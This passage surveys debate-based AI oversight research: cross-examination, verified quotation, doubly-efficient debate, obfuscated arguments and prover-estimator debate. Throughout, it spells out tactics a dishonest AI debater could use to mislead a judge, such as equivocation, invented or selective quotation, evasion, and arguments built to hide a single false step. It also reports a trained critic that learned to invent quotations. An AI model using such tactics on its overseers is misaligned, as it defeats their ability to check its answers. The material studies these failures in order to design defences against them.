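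Working backwards is slow if the calculation has many layers. Alice can instead write down the output of every gate, and Bob can then point to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its two inputs and the output Alice gave for it. Numbering *s* gates takes about log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits, so the judge reads about log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits. For a calculation with a million layers and a trillion gates, working backwards would require the judge to read about a million bits, while checking the gate Bob chose would require about 43.

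The same method can shorten almost any debate. After a long debate, Alice writes out every step that a judge would take to reach a verdict from the transcript, and Bob points to a step she got wrong. The real judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that if a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem, a judge can settle it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They also prove that the judge can't get by with many fewer. Twenty bits have only about a million possible combinations of values, so if any of a million bits of data might change the answer, the judge needs to read about 20.

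Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million bits of data require only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is closer to the minimum than to what their proof guarantees for every problem. For harder problems, the proof guarantees only that some multiple of 20 queries is enough, as with the 43 bits above, though even several times 20 would be very little to read.

The method reduces only the judge's work. Alice may have to write down a trillion outputs, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The proof assumes that both have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much of the reduction remains when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether debates between real language models would reduce the judge's work at all. They also ask what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters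 cannot see, since Alice could not write out the judge's steps in that case.

The judge also has to evaluate what they read. Li and colleagues count how many human judgements a protocol needs, regardless of how much the person must read to make each one. In a logical calculation, the judge checks the last gate against a fixed rule and can't get it wrong, but the last claim in a debate about physics may still need careful thought. Since that claim decides the debate, a judge who gets such claims wrong one time in five will get one debate in five wrong, even if the rest of the honest debater's case was overwhelming.

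The judge also needs some context to understand the last claim. In the OpenAI format, the judge receives the transcripts of all the earlier rounds and may consult them, but should concentrate on the final one. The debaters can number earlier passages and cite them by number. The judge can trust that each number leads to the right text, but the debaters may still dispute what the text means. Barnes and colleagues found that ambiguity became a particular problem once they introduced recursion, because a short claim taken out of a longer argument loses much of the context that made it clear.

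## Holding debaters to what they have said

A dishonest debater can exploit the ambiguity of short claims by equivocating, which means using the same words in different senses at different points. Suppose it argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. X has a weak reading that is true but does not imply Y, and a strong reading that would imply Y but is false. The debater says it meant the weak reading when the opponent challenges X, and the strong one when the opponent challenges the step from X to Y. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

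### Two readings of one claim

In the prime-counting debate, the dishonest debater has to defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose it says that there are three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two between 5 and 10. The second count is right only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, but then the total counts 5 twice. If 5 is excluded, the only prime in that range is 7.

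If the honest debater disputes the count, its opponent says that 5 was included. If it disputes the addition, its opponent says that 5 was left out. The next round covers only the disputed point, so the judge may never see the two answers side by side.

The same thing happened in the physics debates, with a phrase whose meaning was harder to pin down. In one problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg then sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, because more of the ice goes below the waterline. But this extra ice only fills the space the air had occupied, so the displacement of the ice and air together stays the same. The water would spill over only if that total increased.

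| Claim | Reading | Is it true? | Would it support the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are two primes between 5 and 10 | 5 is included | Yes | No, because the total counts 5 twice |
| There are two primes between 5 and 10 | 5 is left out | No | Yes |
| The iceberg's displacement increases | The ice alone | Yes | No, because the total may stay the same |
| The iceberg's displacement increases | The ice and the air | No | Yes |

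"Displacement due to the iceberg" could also mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. The phrase could cover displaced air as well as water. Barnes and colleagues say any of these differences could determine whether a sentence about displacement was correct.

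If only two readings are possible, the honest debater can ask which one its opponent means. It can also tell the judge that the opponent needed the total displacement to increase but is now defending only an increase in the ice's displacement. Barnes and colleagues found that this explanation sometimes worked, but not reliably. They expected more trouble with less familiar concepts, because explaining some concepts precisely takes more text than the judge can read. For those concepts, any explanation that fits into the debate will leave at least two possible readings, and the dishonest debater can still choose between them.

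### Why vague statements can't simply lose

A rule that any debater who makes an ambiguous statement loses would also penalize the honest debater, which has the same 250 characters as its opponent to explain the same concepts. If it says that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, its opponent could ask whether the object includes the trapped air and which sense of "weight" it means. Both questions have good answers, but the original sentence doesn't contain them. The rule would reward debaters for finding loose wording, whether or not it affected the argument.

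Requiring debaters to define their terms in advance helps only a little, because definitions take up space and the words in them can be ambiguous too. The main problem is that a debater can change what it means after seeing which part of its argument is under attack, and the judge can't detect this from the original statement alone.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved at an earlier point.

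1. Whenever a debater writes a claim, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent can later choose one of these statements and ask the copy a question about it, in at most 200 characters. The copy doesn't see anything that happened after the statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has challenged.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
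4. The opponent can show the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument. The transcript names the debater who was questioned.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this is easy with language models. The system can query the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its input, so it doesn't need to store a separate copy. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes.

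In the prime debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "greater than" and "less than". The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then disputes the count, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition instead. The copy has to answer without knowing what the honest debater will attack, because the honest debater can choose after hearing the answer.

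In the iceberg example, "the iceberg's displacement" could cover both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says it covers only the ice, the honest debater argues that an increase for the ice doesn't show that the total increases. If the copy says it covers both, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and so can't sink lower in the water.

A dishonest debater could try to avoid being held to an answer by varying its answers. But the rules let the opponent ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answers to quote. A debater who gives each of two answers half the time will almost certainly give both in ten tries. The opponent can then show the judge two conflicting answers from copies of the debater saved at the same moment, so no later event in the debate can explain the difference.

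However, letting an opponent choose among ten answers can also hurt an honest debater. If the debater answers carelessly one time in twenty, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries, and its opponent can quote that answer. Showing the judge how often each answer came up would reduce this risk, though it would give the judge slightly more to read.

The dishonest debater may also refuse to commit. When asked whether it accepts a claim C, it could reply that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. The honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the evasive replies to the judge. A debater that has avoided taking a position on C also can't easily rely on it later. Even so, Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency was the most likely way to defeat cross-examination.

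Cross-examination can also establish which claims both sides accept, so the judge can take them as given. In argumentation theory, a record of such claims is called a commitment store, which a later section covers. Unlike a written record, cross-examination can hold debaters to details they never wrote down.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination greatly expands the range of questions a debate can settle. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the game that Irving and colleagues proposed can settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can take exponential time to check. These solutions can be exponentially long, so no one, including the judge, could read one in full.

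Suppose a short rule describes a map with 2<sup>300</sup> regions, and the question is whether three colours are enough to colour it without giving any two neighbours the same colour. The dishonest debater falsely says they are. The map is too large for it to write out a colouring. The honest debater can ask it for the colour of one region and then of a neighbour, but the dishonest debater will just name a different colour for the neighbour.

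Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate their answers like this. If the dishonest debater has a fixed colour in mind for every region, two neighbouring regions must share a colour, and the honest debater can ask a separate copy about each. If it doesn't, the honest debater can ask several copies about the same region and quote two conflicting answers. In either case, the judge only needs to read a few words.

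Barnes and colleagues give a similar argument for a long calculation that uses more memory than the judge could read. The dishonest debater describes what the memory contained halfway through, and the honest debater has to decide which half of the calculation to dispute. Any description short enough for the judge fits a vast number of possible contents. Some of these are consistent with the start of the calculation and others with its end, but there may be none consistent with both. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of its opponent about individual bits of memory and narrow the dispute to one incorrect step.

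These arguments assume that the honest debater knows where the conflict is and how the copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues reason that each debater knows whatever the other knows, because both are copies of one model. But two copies defending opposite answers might spend their time on different things and so learn different things. It might help to run both debaters on one shared model, so that each can use what the other has worked out.

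The arguments also assume unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded a year later that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, debate can be trusted only on conclusions that could be checked with that amount of computing. This shrinks the complexity class from NEXP to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. The next section explains what goes wrong when arguments are too large to check within that limit.

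Cross-examination still helps with smaller problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that it can settle any calculation that takes polynomial time with only a fixed number of human judgements. The honest debater does little more work than the calculation requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Their simplest version works like the gate-checking method in the previous section. In their later paper, they use "cross-examination" for this method alone, even though nobody questions a copy.

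Human judgements vary, so the 2023 paper also includes a version in which a debater has to give a probability for each step. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one because of a clear flaw in its methods. It has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study has this flaw. If it says 75% and its opponent disputes this, human raters examine the study, and the estimate stands if about three quarters of them agree that the flaw is there. A number leaves less room for equivocation than a statement that the study is "arguably flawed". However, the proof assumes that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate their ability.

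### Backtracking and teams for human debaters

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues needed substitutes, such as backtracking, to test their rules on people. If a debater gets an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round that the question was about. The person who answered confirms the answer, and the debate restarts from there so the questioner can make different choices. If the debate then ends without anyone going back, both sides could predict every answer they wanted to use. This has much the same effect as having all the answers in writing from the start.

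Backtracking relies on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could prevent the debate from ending by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. Barnes and colleagues accepted this because AI debaters can be copied and so wouldn't need it. Barnes and Christiano later also asked debaters to tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer.

The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the debate, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes only up to the disputed statement, then answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. Alice's team wins if the guess is right, because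 the two answers should be hard to tell apart if Bob hasn't changed his meaning.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this method, and readers of their report soon found problems with it. A random guess is right half the time, so a team with a 10% chance of persuading the judge would gain by making a groundless challenge, even if a wrong guess lost it the debate. The challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, while the other partner sees only part of it. A debater could make a challenge just to show its partner which answers would now be convenient. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, the dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

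One reader suggested limiting challenges to yes-or-no questions, with Alice's team winning outright if Bob and his partner disagreed. Alice's partner would then not need to guess or read anything. But Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might answer it differently, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. Bob and his partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything, although Alice could then word her questions so that "yes" helped her case. Yes-or-no questions also miss some kinds of evasion, but with open questions someone has to decide whether differently worded answers, such as "dog" and "canine", conflict.

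Barnes and Christiano's later version is simpler. The partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement, answers the question in the debater's place. This removes the guess and rewards debaters for writing clear notes. The partner could still get an obscure question wrong if the notes don't cover it.

AI debaters avoid these difficulties, but cross-examination may make their training unstable. It encourages a debater to be consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. If a team always plays rock, its opponents will know and play paper. If both teammates choose at random, they match only one time in three. Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium, meaning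 no pair of strategies that both teams would want to keep. In self-play, the debaters might therefore keep changing strategy without settling on honesty.

### Verified quotation

When a debate is about a document, the judge needs to know what the document says as well as what the debaters mean. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes debates about passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Both debaters read the passage and argue for opposing answers, while the judge sees only their exchange. If one debater invents a sentence and the other denies it is in the passage, the judge cannot check directly who is right.

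Under a rule of verified quotation, software compares quoted words with the source and marks exact matches, and the judge disregards any quotation without a mark. Debaters then can't pass off invented quotations as real or credibly deny that a genuine passage exists. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that learned to invent quotations when its judge was weak, which this rule could have prevented. A later section covers how much quotation improves judges' accuracy.

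The mark shows only that the words appear in the source, so a debater can still quote selectively. In the warehouse example, suppose both load ratings come from an engineer's report. The dishonest debater could quote "150 kilograms per square metre" and leave out that this figure is for the new wing. The honest debater can quote the rest only if it has a turn and enough space left. Requiring debaters to quote whole sentences would prevent this omission, but not one where the qualification comes ten pages later.

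Quotation also can't prove that something is missing from a document. If the honest debater says that nobody inspected the old roof, it has no sentence to quote. But its opponent could disprove the claim with a single quotation, so the judge can give some weight to the opponent's failure to produce one. The debaters may also disagree about what a genuine quotation means, and they usually can't cross-examine the person who wrote it. They can only ask each other how they read it, which at least stops either side from changing its reading later.

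Even a debater who says only true things can choose which ones to mention, how to frame them and in what order. Holland and colleagues show that some of this freedom remains in the version of cross-examination where a debater states a probability for each step. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these probabilities, so a debater can slant them slightly, as described in the first section. Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of successive rounds for errors that keep pointing the same way. This limits the slant, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't control which true claims the debater presents.

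## Arguments too large for either debater to check

The rules on focus and commitment help an honest debater show the judge a flaw it has already found, but they don't help if the debater knows that its opponent's conclusion is false and can't tell which step is wrong. Barnes and colleagues were already working on this problem when they wrote up their 2019 experiments. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could make up a very large argument with a small mistake somewhere and claim that it proved the point.

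Researchers had known for years that perfect play in a debate can take more computing power than any debater has. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that people arguing in ordinary language could often deliberately put an honest opponent in this position. They named this the obfuscated argument problem and reported that they had found no fix.

When one debater offers an obfuscated argument, both know that the conclusion is false. But only a few of the argument's many steps are wrong, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases, the judge faces a complicated argument, and the debaters disagree about whether a flaw is unlikely enough to trust it. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, as will almost every step in the obfuscated one.

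### One false leaf in four

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic, where "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. It then claims that A is true and that A implies F.

The claims that A is true and that A implies F would together prove F, which is false, so one of them must be false. The false claim is the implication if A is true, and A itself otherwise. The honest debater knows this but doesn't know whether A is true, so it can't tell which claim to dispute.

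The dishonest debater then supports each claim with two more, using new unsettled statements B and C. This gives four claims at the bottom of the tree, called leaves:

1. B implies A.
2. If B implies A, then A is true.
3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Leaves 1 and 2 together prove A, and leaves 3 and 4 together prove that A implies F. Exactly one of the four is false.

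| Is A true? | The statement that matters | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | 3 |
| Yes | C is false | 4 |
| No | B is true | 1 |
| No | B is false | 2 |

For example, suppose A and C are both true. Leaves 1 and 2 are true because both end in A. Leaf 3 is false because its premise is true and its conclusion, "A implies F", is false. Leaf 4 is true because its premise is leaf 3, and a false statement implies anything.

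The dishonest debater can repeat this for as many levels as it likes. To support any claim P, it picks an unsettled statement Q and offers "Q implies P" and "if Q implies P, then P". Both are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. Each level therefore doubles the number of leaves without adding a second error. At depth 10, a false claim has 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false.

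Since a debate follows only one path, an honest debater that has to guess at every level reaches the false leaf in one of every 1,024 debates on average. In the rest, the judge sees a true claim and rules for the dishonest debater. The honest debater would have to check 512 leaves to have an even chance of finding the error, while the dishonest debater has to state only the ten pairs of claims along the path.

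The construction depends on statements that the honest debater can't settle. If the honest debater could find out whether A is true, it would know which half of the tree contained the error, and ten such answers would lead it to the false leaf. But the debaters are usually copies of one model, so a statement that the dishonest debater can't settle will probably be just as hard for the honest one.

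### Obfuscated arguments in ordinary language

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. If the claim were very likely to be false, the honest debater would dispute it. The claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer.

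The dishonest debater then supports the claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. It may end up defending something true. If not, it has many false claims that it is allowed to assume, and it can easily use them to argue for a false answer. In the team's examples, nobody could tell at the early branches which half of the tree contained the mistake. Finding it seemed to require checking every claim.

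The judge can't identify these arguments by length alone, because honest arguments can be long too. The team also wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. An expert may know the answer through intuition and shortcuts, but has to give a layperson a long, explicit argument instead. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer when they could not write such an argument in a reasonable time. Since an honest argument may not match how the expert reached the answer, the judge also can't dismiss an argument just because nobody would actually have reasoned that way.

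The evidence comes mostly from the team's own attempts to find the flaws. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried, the team replied that it had not tested this systematically. A better physicist might have found some of the errors. AI systems might be better than people at constructing such arguments.

### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. RSA-2048 is a published number with 2,048 binary digits, the product of two secret primes. The honest debater runs a test that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. To prove that the test works, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable.

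The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false. But if it could always tell which, it could keep narrowing the range and would find a factor after about a thousand steps. Much of modern cryptography relies on factoring such large numbers being infeasible. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake, and say that it doesn't know where the mistake is.

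*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest debater may have to check every interval to find a false one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, it probably has none, whereas failing to find a factor is weak evidence that no factor exists. The judge could learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one.

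This defence works only if the honest debater knows that someone would have found any flaw in its argument, and can convince the judge of this. The team could not see how to do that for the physics arguments. Even in mathematics, people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### Why focus and commitment are not enough

Recursion lets the honest debater take the judge to the flawed part of an argument, but here the debater doesn't know which part is flawed. If it gives up points to choose the next claim, its choice is still a guess. The standing question about whether the claims support the answer doesn't help either. In the logic example, A and "A implies F" do prove F, so the honest debater would lose if it disputed that step.

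Cross-examination catches a debater that changes its story, but a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument without changing its story. It can commit to every detail in advance, and each copy of it can give the same answer. The debater doesn't know where the flaw is, so it doesn't have to hide the flaw when questioned.

Barnes and Christiano also let debaters give probabilities. The honest debater can say that A is 50% likely to be true and that, if it is, there is no chance that A implies F, so the judge knows the debater is claiming that the two can't both be true. Barnes and Christiano also score debaters on how accurate their probabilities are, instead of just picking a winner. Otherwise, a debater who gives a claim a 99.99% chance would usually beat one who correctly gives it 98%, because the claim turns out to be true 98% of the time.

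At depth 10, the honest debater would give each leaf a 99.9% chance of being true, while its opponent might give each one 100%. The score would favour the honest debater on average, but nearly all of its advantage would come from the one debate in 1,024 that reached the false leaf. The judge would have to recognise the error there, and training would get very little signal.

One reader suggested making the obfuscation the subject of the debate. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but thought the honest debater might struggle to justify its suspicion. A physicist who has solved many problems might sense that one approach will get messy and another won't. Such knowledge comes from patterns in experience, but debate is better at checking step-by-step reasoning.

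### Who has to find the flaw

If the objector has to find the flaw in an argument, a dishonest debater wins by making an obfuscated one. Without this requirement, the honest debater could defeat such an argument by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could dismiss any long honest argument in the same way. This is a choice about the burden of proof, which a later section covers as a general rule.

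Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 necessary steps, and the dishonest debater says that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If so, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right, and the judge should reject it. If the chance of error is really 1 in 100,000 per step, the argument is 99% likely to be right.

The judge can't easily tell these cases apart by checking a sample. Even with the higher error rate, 100 steps chosen at random would all be right about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano found the same difficulty in their honest physics arguments, where the debaters' probabilities for a single claim differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

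### Writing out the whole argument

As a fallback, both debaters can write out their arguments in full for a checker to read step by step. Barnes and Christiano suggest that the checker could be a model trained to imitate a human judge. This method works only if the debaters have enough computing power to check that many steps, in which case they don't need a complicated debate.

This is the limit to the class MA (Merlin–Arthur) mentioned in the previous section. Merlin, who is powerful but can't be trusted, sends a written proof to Arthur, who can use random numbers but has only polynomial time to check it. If the answer is yes, some proof must convince Arthur more than two thirds of the time, and if it is no, every proof must fail more than two thirds of the time. Merlin can't use an exponentially long proof, because Arthur wouldn't have time to read it.

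Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to check arguments too long for an unaided person to understand, but that these arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training. A larger argument can be checked if it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong, because random checks can catch that many errors. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

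### Doubly-efficient debate

An argument can be written out in full without a person having to read it all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this for doubly-efficient debate in a 2023 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. The method is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited effort. The simplest version is the gate-checking method described earlier, with written instructions in place of gates. Alice carries out the instructions and records every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the instructions call for human judgement. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, using at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is right; otherwise Bob wins.

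If Alice's answer is wrong, her record must contain at least one wrong step. An honest Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his results with her record. If Alice is honest, Bob can't name a step that fails. The honest debater can check each step and has time to check them all, so an obfuscated argument can't conceal its flaw.

The method suits documents in which one small error can be expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention laws and contracts in which misplaced commas cost governments and companies millions of dollars. A random check of a few sentences would probably miss the comma, and paying a lawyer to read every contract written during training would be too expensive. Bob can read the contracts instead and show a person only the sentence in dispute.

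| | The 2018 game | Doubly-efficient debate, simplest version |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing power | Unlimited | Slightly more than it takes to solve the problem |
| Dishonest debater's computing power | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Human judgements needed | May grow with the problem | A fixed number |

If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the judge's time grows only with log *T* and the length of a question put to a person.

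### When people disagree about a step

Where people's judgements vary, Alice gives the probability that each one is yes, as in the caffeine example from the previous section. A definite answer must be recorded before the next step can begin, and neither debater should be able to choose the answer that suits it. Each therefore supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no more than Alice's probability, the answer is yes. For example, if the probability is 75% and the numbers are 0.6 and 0.7, the sum is 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so the answer is yes. The result is random as long as at least one debater picks its number at random.

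Bob can stop the debate if he thinks a probability is wrong, and human raters then settle that one judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that rate. The guarantee requires a task whose result doesn't change too much with small errors in the probabilities, such as averaging many yes-or-no answers. It doesn't cover finding whether the number of yeses is odd or even, because one changed answer reverses the result.

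The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, a disputed judgement needs about 20 million ratings even when the task doesn't magnify errors. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough, so this figure doesn't predict how many a real debate would need. But the theorem doesn't show that the method is affordable with human raters.

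### What the method covers

The guarantee covers two kinds of task. In one, a person supplies the instructions, such as a plan for reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and the AI system carries them out. In the other, the system proposes its own plan and gives an argument for it that careful people could check with enough time. The second kind corresponds to the complexity classes NP and MA with access to human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate therefore stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, but it greatly reduces how much of the argument a person has to check.

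The judge's quick check depends on having an opponent. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) note in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that a single AI system can't give a judge one for every task that relies on outside judgements. Debate avoids this limit by assuming that one debater is honest, which the paper calls a strong assumption. If Bob misses Alice's error or names the wrong step, a false answer wins.

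The honest debater also has to produce the whole argument in terms that people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes software. The system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With recursion, it would have to explain only the parts that its opponent disputed.

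### Why recursion brings the problem back

An AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the solution. Suppose it needs 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, so a full explanation would take a million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a protocol in which one debater, Alice, writes only the original 1,000 steps. The other debater, Bob, disputes one of them, and Alice then explains that step in full. She writes about 2,000 steps in total.

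But some of the 1,000 steps may be questions that neither debater can answer. Alice can state answers to them anyway and get exactly one wrong, as with the intervals in the RSA-2048 example. Bob doesn't know which step to dispute, and checking them all would take a million steps again, so the recursion no longer saves any work.

One possible remedy is to let Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring example, he could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. He knows the answer, so he can expose a false one. This works only if Bob can create problems whose solutions he already knows and Alice can't distinguish them from the problems in the debate.

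For some problems, Bob can't easily create an example with a known solution. One is finding an input that makes a cryptographic hash function give a particular fixed output. The function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. But if Bob may choose the output, he can pick an input and calculate what it gives.

A reader also pointed out that Alice could simply answer "I don't know" to Bob's test. That would count against her only if the judge knew that the test was about as hard as the disputed question, and the researchers did not know how to establish this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions that debate has to meet. Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, instead accepts only arguments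 that can withstand small errors in their supporting claims.

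## Limiting how fragile an argument may be

An obfuscated argument works because one wrong step among many can make the conclusion false. If the conclusion could be false only when many of its supporting claims were also false, a dishonest debater would have to defend many errors at once, and someone who checked claims at random would probably find one. Researchers have therefore designed protocols that limit the sensitivity of a decomposition, which is a set of subclaims that a debater offers as together settling a larger claim. Sensitivity is how easily a few wrong subclaims can overturn the conclusion.

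### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocols described so far, Bob has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. His job is easier in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

1. Alice answers the question with "yes" or "no", and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if a random draw based on Bob's estimate matches her answer.
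2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim. He may give different estimates depending on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The system works out what Bob's new estimates imply about the current claim and compares this with his earlier estimate. Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
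5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged. It becomes the current claim, the stakes rise by a fixed factor, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge decides the current claim, and the system compares Bob's estimate with the verdict.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 20% chance and Alice says this is too low. If his estimates for her subclaims together imply a 70% chance, she gains 50 points and Bob loses 50. Bob therefore has to stay consistent from round to round and agree with the judge at the end.

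Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob would usually fail if he had to pick the false one, but here he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says one of these estimates is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a program written as one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

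Alice could do better if she knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. When a reader raised this, Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows. He thinks this should hold if they are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or her context, but not if Alice is a stronger model.

For evenly matched debaters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with somewhat more computing power than Alice, can give estimates that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The proof's bound on the computing power he needs grows at least fourfold with every subclaim added to a round, so it is useful only if Alice offers a few at a time. The proof shows that good estimates exist, but its procedure for constructing them uses the correct answers at every step, so training would have to produce the estimates some other way.

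### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on ten subclaims all being true. Bob says that the claim is certainly false but gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, as if one of the ten were false and he didn't know which. These estimates are consistent with each other. Bob is wrong by 100 percentage points about the claim, but Alice can't show that he is wrong by more than 10 about any subclaim.

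An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. The 2025 version of the paper required the error about the claim to be smaller than the largest error about a subclaim. The current version allows it to be up to ρ (rho) times the largest subclaim error, where the designer sets ρ. In the example, ρ would have to be at least 10.

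The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that Bob can't gain by spreading an error across many subclaims. If ρ is 4 and Bob misjudges a claim by 40 points, he can stay consistent only by misjudging at least one subclaim by 10 points or more. A 10-point error in the next round is penalized as much as a 40-point error in this one. But this makes the stakes in early rounds small compared with those in later ones. With three levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can be sure of only 1/256 of the final round's stake, so training needs many debates to tell honest play from dishonest play.

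A dishonest Alice gains nothing on average from an unstable argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. Alice can make an argument stable by offering many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, an error-correction method that goes back to John von Neumann. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Sixty papers that all rely on one biased survey are closer to one piece of evidence than to sixty. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if even three pieces of evidence are independent.

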